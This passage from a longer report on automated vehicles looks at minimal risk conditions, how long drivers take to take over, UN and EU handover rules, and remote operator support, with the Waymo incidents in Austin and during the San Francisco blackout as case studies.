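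A *remote intervention operator* (the EU rules' term) then performs what Kröger and Brettin call a health check. The operator identifies the stranded car, finds out what is happening inside and around it, and checks whether the cause of the stop has gone. If it has, the car can rejoin traffic. Otherwise, the operator has to arrange to have the car removed or consider moving it a short way with reduced performance.

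Most of the operator's information comes from the car, which may be faulty. If a camera failure caused the stop, the operator may be looking at the road through the remaining cameras. A passenger or technician at the scene can provide independent evidence, but a robotaxi may be empty and the technician may be half an hour away.

### Staying, rejoining or limping elsewhere

The right choice also depends on where the car has stopped. Kröger and Brettin discuss the main combinations as illustrations, not as fixed rules.

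| Where the car stopped | Something in the car has failed | The car met conditions outside its ODD or its design |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway lane | Limp to the shoulder, if it still can | Check at once whether it can continue |
| Motorway shoulder | Stay, limp to an exit, or rejoin if the check allows it | Stay until conditions improve, then weigh the risk of rejoining |
| City traffic lane | Move aside, unless moving adds risk | Move aside slowly, if that is safe outside the ODD |
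| Side of a city road | Stay and arrange recovery | Stay, or rejoin once the cause has gone |

*Limping*, or driving a short distance with reduced capability, can make things worse. The operator's connection could drop halfway, or the fault could make the car swerve into a faster lane. Drivers who have got used to a stationary car may not expect it to move.

Rejoining a motorway is dangerous even for a car in good working order. Accelerating at 2 m/s², it needs about 14 seconds and 193 metres to reach 100 km/h. A lorry travelling at that speed covers 386 metres in the same time, so if the car pulls straight out from the shoulder, the lorry must be at least 193 metres behind or it will have to slow down. A car that can manage only 40 km/h never reaches the speed of the traffic. Kröger and Brettin accept that an operator may therefore leave a car on the shoulder even when it is able to drive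 on.

They also worked through five of the causes in "scenario trees", chains of yes-or-no questions that lead to different outcomes. In most cases the car could begin its manoeuvre safely and reach an MRC. In some, it would have kept driving against traffic rules or outside its design conditions, which suggests somebody should monitor it from outside. Many chains ended with the car returning to the road temporarily, sometimes with a partly defective ADS.

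The trees came from two brainstorming sessions with at most eight people, and the questions have no probabilities attached. The trees are useful for finding situations that a manufacturer has overlooked, but they cannot show how common those situations are. The analysis also covers only privately owned cars. In a fleet, several vehicles could stop for the same reason and not all fit on the shoulder.

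### Who confirms that the cause has gone

Under the EU rules for fully automated vehicles, a car may leave an MRC only after its self-checks, an operator, or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. A car that stopped for fog could therefore restart by itself when the fog lifts. Under the ISO standard, which always requires human interaction, the car would have to wait for a person.

That wait could be long when many cars stop together, though cars that run self-checks don't have to queue for an operator. If fog halts 200 cars and ten operators need two minutes for each, the last car waits 40 minutes, which exceeds California's threshold if the car is blocking a fire engine. In the San Francisco blackout, responders who tried to reach the companies reportedly waited up to 53 minutes.

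But a self-check finds only the kinds of problem it was built to find. It can confirm that a sensor is working again or that the radio connection has returned. It may well find nothing wrong with a car that has misunderstood a scene, as the Cruise robotaxi did with no fault in its hardware. A person might notice the mistake, provided the "human interaction" is a real inspection rather than an operator pressing a button every few seconds to approve restarts.

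The better rule would depend on why the car stopped. Software could reasonably end a stop caused by rain, fog or a lost connection, because the car can measure whether the condition has passed. A person should approve the restart after any contact, after a fault that disappears without explanation, and whenever the car cannot identify the cause of the stop.

Neither approach deals fully with a car whose fault remains. If a lidar is broken, no check can confirm that the cause has gone, and Kröger and Brettin found no instructions in the regulations for removing such a car from the road. Once the vehicle is standing still after its manoeuvre, the European Commission does allow an operator to ask the ADS to use its remaining capability to reach "a nearby preferable location" at no more than 6 km/h. The operator may not drive the vehicle, so this is possible only if enough of the ADS still works.

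At 6 km/h, a car covers 20 metres in 12 seconds, which is quick enough to clear a junction for an ambulance. On a motorway, traffic travels more than 300 metres in those 12 seconds, so a car stopped in the middle lane may still have to wait for somebody to close the road before moving.

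## Handing control to the person in the driver's seat

Unlike a robotaxi, a car with a driver on board can default to prompting that person to take over. If they take over well, the car doesn't have to stop in traffic, and nobody has to restart it afterwards. But at level 3 the person may be reading or watching a film when the prompt comes, so this default works only if they can get ready before the car reaches the limit of what it can handle.

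### The steps of a takeover

The driver first has to notice the transition demand, usually a sound and a message on a screen. They look up, put down whatever they are holding, and move their hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals. They must also work out what the surrounding vehicles are doing, choose whether to brake or steer, and act. These steps can overlap, so a driver's hands may reach the wheel before they have understood the scene.

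Researchers usually measure *takeover time* from the takeover demand to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by two degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way. The *time budget* is the time from the demand until the automated driving system (ADS) can no longer cope, for example at a blocked lane. A short takeover time does not show that the takeover was safe, because a driver can respond quickly and still pull out in front of a lorry.

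### How long people take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies covering 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different conditions, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

Much of this range reflects how urgent the situation was. In one experiment drivers took an average of 0.87 seconds to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign, while in another they took 19.8 seconds to respond to a 60-second countdown. People who have more time use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so a driver who takes over slowly might have been able to do it faster.

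*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reviewed 25 earlier studies and found that most concerned urgent situations, with drivers given about six seconds on average to take over. Eriksson and Stanton therefore asked 26 people in a simulator to take over at 70 mph (113 km/h) with no hazard ahead, while either reading a newspaper or monitoring the system. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and those who were reading were slower and varied more.

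| Time | Distance at 60 km/h | At 100 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.72 seconds, the mean in Zhang and colleagues | 45 m | 76 m | 98 m |
| 7 seconds, a common time budget in experiments | 117 m | 194 m | 253 m |
| 10 seconds | 167 m | 278 m | 361 m |
| 25.7 seconds, the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton | 428 m | 714 m | 928 m |

A designer who plans for the average driver will leave many others too little time to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times typically have a long tail, with most drivers responding fairly quickly and some taking much longer. Published averages also tend to leave out the worst cases, because a driver who never responds has no takeover time to include.

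Small experiments reveal little about that tail. If all 26 people in a study respond in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 11%. In a fleet with a million transition demands a year, even a failure rate of one in 1,000 would leave 1,000 cars without a driver. Zhang and colleagues warn that their averages cannot show how long a time budget must be for safety.

Nearly all of the studies in their analysis took place in simulators, and only five used a real car. Nobody can get hurt in a simulator, so drivers may feel less need to hurry. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, which took an average of 1.14 seconds. That is less than half the average in the meta-analysis, but a driver who is already watching the road can skip several steps that a level 3 driver has to complete.

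### Taking over quickly and crashing anyway

An experiment in France shows how much can go wrong after the driver has responded. Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, put 118 people in a simulated level 3 car travelling at 110 km/h, where they read a text on a side screen for about six minutes. Two seconds after the text stopped, the vehicle in front changed lane and revealed a stationary one. The car issued a takeover request eight seconds before it would reach the stationary vehicle, while two faster vehicles were approaching in the next lane.

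Of the 113 people in the final analysis, 50 (44%) crashed, mostly into the first of the faster vehicles. This rate covers only people who took over, because the researchers had already excluded five people for technical problems or improper responses, including not responding at all. Those who avoided a crash remembered the other vehicles' positions and speeds slightly better, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

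The researchers deliberately chose a scenario that had split an earlier group of drivers roughly in half, so this rate is not an estimate for real roads. But the car had 244 metres to stop, and braking at 3 m/s² would have taken only 156 metres. Of the 63 people who succeeded, 41 stopped or slowed down a lot before changing lane. The car could have stopped or slowed down by itself, which would have been a better default than asking someone who had been reading to find a gap in fast traffic.

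The formula for asking a person includes G, the expected loss after a good answer. In a handover, the driver may take control before the deadline and still make the wrong choice, so G has to include that chance.

Recordings from real roads also show that danger can increase after a driver takes control. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers supervising level 2 cars and examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the assistance switched off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

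The selection explains part of this result, because a gap that is still closing at handover will usually shrink further before the brakes take effect. The result still shows that even drivers who are supposed to be watching, and who often start to brake or steer before the system switches off, need another second or so to reverse the danger. A level 3 driver who has been reading would probably need longer. The result does not show that leaving the assistance on would have been safer.

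Liang and colleagues recommend a time budget with two parts, the driver's predicted takeover time and a buffer for dealing with the situation after taking control. Recommended budgets in the studies they compared ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. The average takeover time was 2.65 seconds, and the average buffer was 6 seconds, more than twice as long. At 130 km/h, a car travels 312 metres in the combined 8.65 seconds.

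Some current level 2 cars give far less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests in which two cars drifted out of their lanes. On average, one car asked the driver to take over 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Both warnings were shorter than the shortest average takeover time in the 129 studies.

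### Phones, sleep and practice

In the meta-analysis, using a handheld device added an average of 1.33 seconds to takeover time, during which a car at 130 km/h travels 48 metres. A visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not use handheld devices when an urgent takeover is possible, and suggest a mounted screen as a safer option.

Mental distraction may affect how well people drive after taking over more than how quickly they react. Schnebelen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which drivers given a harder task returned their hands to the wheel no later, but their takeover was significantly worse. A car that checks only for hands on the wheel would not detect this problem.

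Sleep is harder because a person who has just woken up may be able to press a button but not to drive. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) told 24 people who had slept little the night before to nap during simulated automated drives of 20, 40 and 60 minutes. The car then raised the reclined seat, sounded an alarm and gave them 30 seconds to take over on a straight, empty road.

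People who woke from the lightest stage of sleep were slower to take over. Those who woke from deeper stages were not significantly slower, but made more errors once they were driving. Their heart rates rose while their brain activity still showed signs of sleep, so an alarm may make a driver tense before it makes them alert.

Tomzig and colleagues point out that aviation guidelines recommend 15 to 20 minutes between a pilot's nap and a return to duty. In 15 minutes at 130 km/h, a car travels more than 32 kilometres. The car could give that much notice of a planned motorway exit, but none of its sensors could detect an obstacle that far ahead.

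Practice makes people faster at taking over. In the meta-analysis, people responded about one second faster to their second takeover in an experiment than to their first. Most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, so the average response times are probably shorter than those of an owner who hasn't been asked to take over for months. Practice may not help with the harder steps, though. In a training experiment that Schnebelen and colleagues describe, practical lessons made people quicker to regain control but did not improve where they looked.

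A car might be able to measure how ready its driver is and adjust the warning accordingly. In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to predict reaction times from eye movements in the five seconds before a takeover, but only 108 of their 168 trials, from 27 of 42 people, had valid data. A car that relied on such measurements would still need a default for drivers whose readiness it could not measure. It also could not give a slow driver a longer warning if the hazard had only just come into view.

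### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) contains the main international rules for handovers and now covers speeds of up to 130 km/h. It distinguishes planned events, such as reaching the exit where the automated part of the trip ends, from unplanned ones, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry. Both require a transition demand.

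Before a planned event, the system must demand that the driver take over while the car still has time to stop by itself. For an unplanned event, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. If the driver does not respond, the minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) may begin no earlier than ten seconds after the demand. After a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, the MRM may begin at once.

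A car at 130 km/h covers 361 metres in those ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 163 metres, so it stops 524 metres from where the demand began. At the original limit of 60 km/h, the total was about 200 metres.

The car must wait at least ten seconds for the driver to respond, and the system must keep driving safely throughout, but the car may reach a hazard sooner than that. The regulation also requires an emergency manoeuvre when the car could avoid a collision only by braking at 5 m/s² or more. A car travelling at 130 km/h reaches that point about 130 metres from a stationary obstacle. An obstacle between 130 and 361 metres away is therefore less than ten seconds ahead but not yet an emergency under the regulation, and the car has to start slowing for it without waiting for the driver.

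When the system issues a demand, it must also switch off any film or game on the car's own screens. That quickly removes one distraction, but it doesn't affect the driver's phone, and a phone is what distracted the operator in the Tempe crash.

### The proposals of October 2026

The UN's newer driving rules, adopted in June 2026, also allow systems that rely on a *fallback user*, a person in the vehicle who takes over on request. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation, submitted amendments for a working group meeting on 6–9 October. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the amendments.

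Under the central proposal, the ADS must go to a mitigated risk condition if too little time remains for a safe handover, or if it cannot complete a handover it has started. This is meant to avoid giving control to someone who is not ready. The summaries do not define "too little time" in seconds, so a manufacturer would have to determine it for each situation and justify the answer. On the evidence above, two or three seconds would be too little for a driver who has been reading, even though the average driver in an experiment responds by then.

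The sponsors also want to change the test of whether the person is ready. Instead of touching the steering wheel, the person would have to be physically positioned to use the controls and respond appropriately to the handover. This is a clear improvement, because people can put their hands on the wheel long before they understand the traffic. The proposal would also let the person look at several areas relevant to driving instead of only one. This makes sense because a driver taking over may need to check the mirrors as well as the road ahead, although looking in the right places does not prove that the driver has understood what is there.

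During the handover, the automated driving system would gradually reduce its control as the person took over, and could increase it again if the car started to respond unsafely. This could stop a startled driver from swerving into the next lane. However, the system may have requested the handover because it could not interpret the road ahead. If the driver steers sharply around debris that the system has not detected, it could classify a correct manoeuvre as unsafe and resist it. Manufacturers would need to test for this error as carefully as they test whether the system prevents dangerous swerves.

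Another amendment would suspend activities that the vehicle provides and that the driver may do only while the ADS is driving. Like the older regulation, it does not cover the driver's own phone. The sponsors' planned warnings, which use stronger sounds or vibrations if the driver does not re-engage, may partly make up for this.

Sending more cars to a mitigated risk condition will leave some of them stopped in a live lane. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes that systems with and without a fallback user should both aim to stop in a safe location after leaving their operational design domain (ODD). This is a sensible condition to add to the October proposals, because a person in the seat who has not responded cannot make a bad stopping place safer.

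None of these amendments is in force. The working group that will consider them holds its first meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

### Planned exits and sudden hazards

Manufacturers have a good case for planned handovers. A car that can drive only on motorways has to hand over somewhere, and the exit's location is known in advance. At 130 km/h, a demand 5 kilometres before the exit gives the driver more than two minutes, about five times as long as the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment needed. If nobody responds, the car still has time to choose a good stopping place. A competent driver who takes over can finish a trip that the ADS could not.

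Planned handovers should give drivers more warning than experiments on emergencies do. Eriksson said in the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) that a warning of about seven seconds could lead drivers to swerve, change lane suddenly or brake harshly. Those risks may be worth taking to avoid a crash, but there is no reason to take them at an ordinary exit.

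If the demand to take over comes very early, a driver who sees no reason to act may treat it as a false alarm. The October proposals include a useful remedy, which is an early notice to prepare that would not count as the start of the handover. The driver could put the phone away and look around before the formal demand came, nearer the exit. If the driver didn't respond to the notice, the car could also plan its stop before it had to begin one.

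The human-factors case against urgent handovers applies to hazards that the car detects only a few seconds ahead. Suppose a car at 130 km/h detects a fallen load 200 metres away. Braking at 4 m/s², it needs 163 metres to stop, so it can wait only about one second before braking. A driver who takes over after 2.72 seconds and brakes immediately would have to brake at about 6.4 m/s² to stop in time. A driver who takes five seconds has less than 20 metres left. The car should therefore brake first and let the driver decide how to get past the load once it has slowed or stopped.

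Many events fall between these two, such as roadworks or a bank of fog that the car detects 400 metres ahead. At a constant 130 km/h, the car would reach the hazard in 11 seconds. If it starts braking at 2 m/s² when it issues the demand, it stops after 18 seconds and 326 metres. The driver has seven more seconds to respond, and if they don't, the car stops before the hazard. It may still be in a motorway lane, so where there is a clear shoulder, the car should use the extra time to move towards it.

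## Asking a remote operator

A driverless car has nobody on board who can take over, but it can ask a person somewhere else for help. That person may be in another country or already busy with another car. Aurora (2026), whose system drives lorries, compares its remote specialists to the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers. Many factors besides connection speed affect whether the answer arrives before the deadline.

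### One request, from the car to a person and back

Suppose a robotaxi reaches a junction where the traffic lights seem to be off. Its software has a rule for dark lights, but low sun is shining on the lenses and one of them might be lit. Before the software can ask a remote operator, it has to detect that its confidence is too low to apply the rule. Asking too readily wastes people's time, but if the software asks too rarely, the car will sometimes cross a junction it has misread.

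The request then goes through several steps. The times here are illustrative.

| Step | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| The car uploads its images and question | 0.15 |
| The request waits for a free agent | 1 |
| The agent works out what is happening | 5 |
| The agent chooses an answer | 2 |
| The answer travels back | 0.15 |
| The car checks the answer against its latest sensor readings | 0.1 |

*Network latency* is the delay in carrying data, here 0.3 seconds. *Response time* is the whole delay until the car has a usable answer, here 8.4 seconds. A car moving at 13.4 m/s (about 48 km/h) travels 113 metres in that time. If the request had to wait two minutes for an agent, the response time would be about 15 times as long, but the latency would not change.

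How long a remote agent needs to respond depends partly on what the robot asks. At Waymo, the simplest tasks include checking whether a car is empty or clean, and the harder ones include suggesting a path around an obstacle. Motional's cars come to a safe stop and send a proposed plan, which the agent can approve or replace, for example with two lane changes around a blocked pick-up area. A yes-or-no question is quicker to answer but gives the agent less opportunity to point out something else in the scene.

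The final check protects against outdated answers. In its letter, Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. May Mobility, which supplies driverless vehicles to transit authorities, blocks commands that have expired.

### Assistance, driving and termination

In *remote assistance*, a distant person gives information or advice while the automated driving system (ADS) keeps driving. In *remote driving*, the person steers, brakes and accelerates. A paper the UK submitted to the UN working group in October 2026, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, adds two categories. *Remote fleet management* means observing vehicles without driving them, and *remote termination* disables automated driving features until somebody lifts the order.

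Network delay matters more for some of these functions than for others. An extra half-second hardly affects advice to a parked car, but it could make a remotely driven car leave its lane. Termination needs a safe way to end the drive, because the car may be travelling at motorway speed when the order arrives. A second UK paper therefore lists remote termination among the reasons for going to a mitigated risk condition.

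The UN's new driving rules are vague about most aspects of remote support. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, the draft referred to remote functions 19 times but defined only remote termination. In a proposed change to the guidance, "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" mean the same thing, and the automated driving system (ADS) keeps driving during both. The UK suggests agreeing on categories and definitions first, then possibly adding requirements, including one for how an ADS performs when the remote support it expects does not come. That requirement would be the most valuable, because a car still needs a default action when no operator responds.

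In the European Union, a remote operator may not drive a fully automated vehicle, but a system may still depend on remote help. If it needs that help to operate safely, its safety demonstration must also cover the help, according to DGITM (2024), the French government's transport directorate. This is a sensible principle that, applied strictly, would require a manufacturer to show that it has enough staff as well as good software.

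The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. NHTSA has proposed a chapter on it in new voluntary guidance, and the public can comment on the proposal until 31 July 2027.

### What seven companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote operations work. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* combines their letters with later correspondence.

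| Company | One-way latency (milliseconds) | Response time | Staff | Can a remote person move the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Not given | Texas and Pennsylvania, number not given | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140, at worst 500 | Not given | "Relatively small number", in Michigan | No |
| Motional | 300 to the agent, 80 back | Not given | Las Vegas, number not given | No |
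| Nuro | 200 | Not given | United States, number not given | No |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given | Texas and California, number not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Waymo | Median 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | On average "a matter of seconds" | About 70 on duty, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Only by prompting a stopped car to creep at 2 mph |
| Zoox | At worst 333 | Not given | Several US centres, number not given | No |

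Tesla's operators can take control only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped and every other option has failed. Tesla says this gets a badly placed car out of the way without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a tool for moving a car fully out of the lane when it has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road. As of February, Waymo had never used it outside training.

Aurora's lorries have no remote control, which Aurora presents as a security advantage because attackers have no such control to exploit. But if a lorry's own system cannot move it, the lorry has to wait for somebody to arrive.

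Markey's office stresses that Waymo's latency is two-thirds higher for overseas agents than for domestic ones, and sees this as undermining Waymo's argument that physical distance matters less than the network. Waymo had already said that its American centres have the same latency despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. Both may be right, but the difference between overseas and domestic latency is only a tenth of a second, and a car at 13.4 m/s travels 1.3 metres in that time. If an answer takes eight seconds, the agent's location adds little to the delay.

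The more important gap is in the response times, which only Waymo described, and only as an average without a figure. Even if the average is a few seconds, one request in 1,000 could take ten minutes. To set a default, an engineer needs to know how often an answer takes longer than the car can safely wait.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Waymo argued that the number of requests reveals little about its system, because the car resolves the vast majority before an agent answers. That may be true of its driving ability, but every unresolved request still takes up an agent's time. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. These are shares, so they do not show whether the total number of interactions fell.

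Waymo had more than 3,000 cars in February and 70 agents on duty, or roughly 43 cars per agent. That ratio isn't alarming in itself because, unlike Uber's operator in Tempe, these agents don't watch the road continuously, and each returns to a common pool after every answer. Whether 70 agents are enough depends on how often the cars request help, which Waymo doesn't disclose.

Several companies design their vehicles to pull over or stop if the connection fails. Markey's office interprets this as a sign that the vehicles depend on people. It could equally be a precaution, since a car that can drive without help may still be safer at the kerb if nobody can reach it. Figures on how often cars get stuck after losing their connection would help show which explanation is right, but the companies didn't publish those either.

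According to Waymo's letter, a Waymo car alerts an agent about a tenth of a second after detecting a collision, but it is designed to pull over with or without the agent's confirmation. The Cruise robotaxi was pulling over after a collision when it dragged a woman. Waymo does not explain in the letter how its car would make sure nobody is underneath before it pulls over.

### Driving over a delayed connection

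A remote driver sees the road as it was a moment ago, and steering commands take another moment to reach the car. If the car drifts towards the kerb, it drifts further before the correction arrives. During that delay, the video still shows the car drifting, so the driver may keep turning and overshoot.

According to Markey's office, Neumeier and colleagues' *Teleoperation* (2019) suggests that a latency of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car covers about 4 metres at 50 km/h and 1.3 metres at Tesla's limit of 10 mph. The danger therefore depends on speed as well as latency, so no single latency can separate safe connections from unsafe ones. The finding does not apply to remote assistance, and Markey's office acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous latency for it.

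A connection can also fail completely. If a car takes half a second to detect the failure and then brakes at 4 m/s², it stops in about 31 metres from 50 km/h, but in less than 5 metres from 10 mph (16 km/h). One proposed safeguard, the "free corridor", keeps enough empty road ahead of a remotely driven vehicle for it to brake. Another is to plan routes only through areas with good network coverage and to lower the speed where the connection is weaker. Both reduce the risk, but the free corridor does nothing about the traffic behind, and route planning relies on a mobile network that the vehicle's maker does not control.

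In May 2026 Brettin and colleagues proposed a stricter rule, under which a remote operator may drive or assist a vehicle only where the vehicle could perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without the connection. In their example, a car reaches roadworks it cannot handle and calls a remote operator to take it through. If the connection drops halfway, the car's automated driving system (ADS) cannot be relied on to take over, because it was not designed for the roadworks.

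The separate stopping system proposed for such vehicles would be the backup instead, and remote operation would be limited to the conditions in which that system works. Safety would then no longer depend on the connection, so engineers could treat it as a matter of quality. Calling for help also would not extend a vehicle's operating conditions without limit, contrary to what some advocates of remote driving hope. For example, a vehicle could not go into a flood just because a person was willing to steer it there.

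The argument is sound, but the new system would face much of the same difficulty. To stop safely among roadworks, it must detect workers, barriers and the vehicles behind, which are among the things the ADS could not handle. Stopping is still easier than driving all the way through. Brettin and colleagues illustrate the proposal with an example and have not tested such a system on the road. They also allow for exceptions in disasters and emergencies, where leaving the vehicle in place might be worse than driving it without a backup.

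### A wrong answer in Austin

A remote operator can answer quickly over a good connection and still be wrong. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the clearest documented case.

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were extended, so traffic in both directions had to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

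The car's default action, staying where it was, was correct. It moved only because it asked the remote operator and followed the answer.

Markey's office asks whether the agent held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. Half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need only a local licence, but this one was in Michigan. A slow connection is also an unlikely explanation, because the bus stood still with its arms out the whole time. The agent may have had a poor view, misunderstood the question or hurried. Waymo scores its agents on speed as well as accuracy. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

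The case also exposes a weakness in all seven companies' assurance that a vehicle will reject dangerous advice. A car can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist, but it will have much more difficulty rejecting a wrong answer to a question it could not resolve itself. The path past the bus was clear of vehicles, and the danger was that a child might step out.

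The software can reduce this problem by combining the answer with its own estimate, instead of discarding that estimate. Suppose the car is 80% sure that the bus is loading, and agents give the wrong answer 2% of the time. After a "No", the odds that the bus is loading fall from 4 to 1 to about 4 to 49, or nearly 8%. If passing a loading bus is 99 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should stay put whenever the probability of loading is above 1%, so it should stay here. It could ask a second agent, though two people looking at the same bad image may make the same mistake.

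The January incident in Austin was one of several. Since October 2025, NHTSA had been investigating Waymo cars that passed school buses. On 10 December, a month before the Austin incident, Waymo notified the agency of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation started a blackout, during which Waymo robotaxis did not get the answers they needed from remote operators. According to The Voice of San Francisco, just over 800 of the robotaxis entered the affected area between noon and 11 pm.

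The cars coped well at first. They treated dark junctions as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But as the blackout continued into the evening, more and more cars asked a person to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product for driving behaviour, told a city hearing in March 2026 that response times became longer than usual and some cars stayed at junctions while they waited.

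Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment. They had worked in smaller power cuts, but in this one a spike in requests created a backlog when streets were already jammed and police were directing traffic by hand at some junctions.

Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops in the area affected by the power outage, about two for each car that entered it. Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that each stop lasted at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county transport authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, so most stops evidently ended without manual retrieval. But even a temporary stop could do harm, and one ambulance was stuck for 40 minutes.

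Some robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford CIS pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats every car as a separate problem. An agent could correctly tell one car to proceed while another robotaxi, waiting for a different agent, blocked its way.

The surge also slowed Waymo's phone line for emergency crews. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times. Axios reports that the mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road. Waymo had kept the service running partly so that passengers could finish their trips, and partly because the power company's forecasts for restoring electricity were too optimistic. It then told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

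Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. The distinction is useful but hard to apply here, because managers decided how many agents to employ and when to suspend the service, while engineers decided that a car should stop at a junction until a person replied. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the government needs to regulate remote operations.

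Waymo's main remedy was a software update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also gave its hotline staff more training and set up a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo cited trade secrets in January when California's utilities regulator asked how many cars had stalled. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more staff.

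The update should prevent many needless requests, but it makes the cars rely more on the four-way-stop rule. That rule is wrong at a junction where a police officer is directing traffic, and a car that asks for help less often has to recognise the officer on its own.

### Why a queue grows so quickly

We can calculate a lower limit on how long cars must wait in such an event. Suppose N cars are in the affected area. Each drives for an average of Z minutes between receiving one answer and sending its next request, then waits an average of W minutes for an answer, including the S minutes that an agent spends on it. Each car therefore makes one request every Z + W minutes on average, and the N cars together make N/(Z + W) requests a minute.

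If c agents are free to help, they can give at most c/S answers a minute. In the long run the cars cannot receive answers faster than that, so N/(Z + W) is at most c/S, which rearranges to:

W ≥ N·S/c − Z

If 600 cars each go two minutes between requests and each answer takes half a minute, the average wait is at least 2.3 minutes with 70 free agents and at least 13 minutes with 20. These inputs are illustrative. Real waits would be longer because requests arrive unevenly and some agents would be idle at times.

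| Change to the example | Free agents | Minutes per answer | Minutes between requests | Minimum average wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Most agents are busy elsewhere | 20 | 0.5 | 2 | 13 |
| Each answer takes longer | 70 | 2 | 2 | 15.1 |
| Cars ask half as often | 70 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| More agents | 120 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

In the last two rows the agents can keep up, and the minimum wait is the time an agent takes to answer. Doubling the time between requests helps as much as adding 50 agents, which strongly supports Waymo's software update.

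The same company could look overstaffed on an ordinary day. If 3,000 cars each request help once an hour, independently of one another, 50 requests arrive a minute and keep an average of 25 agents busy. Random variation would almost never occupy all 70. But in a blackout, hundreds of cars send the same question at the same time. The other 2,400 cars still need about 20 agents, which leaves 50 for the 600 affected by the blackout, and the minimum wait rises to four minutes. This resembles the common-cause failures that disable duplicate hardware, because the agents are a backup for every car and are least able to help when many cars need them at once.

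Based on the published figures, the number of requests was probably not the only problem in San Francisco. Even if all 7,000 crossings had led to requests within two hours, agents would have received about 58 requests a minute. Seventy agents who took half a minute per request could answer 140 a minute. So the answers probably took much longer than half a minute, or far fewer than 70 agents were available for this kind of request, or stuck cars sent repeated requests. Waymo's agents serve six cities and may handle only the types of request they are certified for. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without the times of the requests and answers, and each problem would need a different remedy.

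The most obvious remedy is to employ more people. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who led the hearing, urged Waymo to have a much larger workforce available in emergencies. But these people would have little to do for most of the year and would still need regular training. It would be cheaper to answer a question once for all the cars that face it. An agent who has confirmed that a whole district has lost power could pass this on to every car there, though a wrong answer would then affect all of them too.

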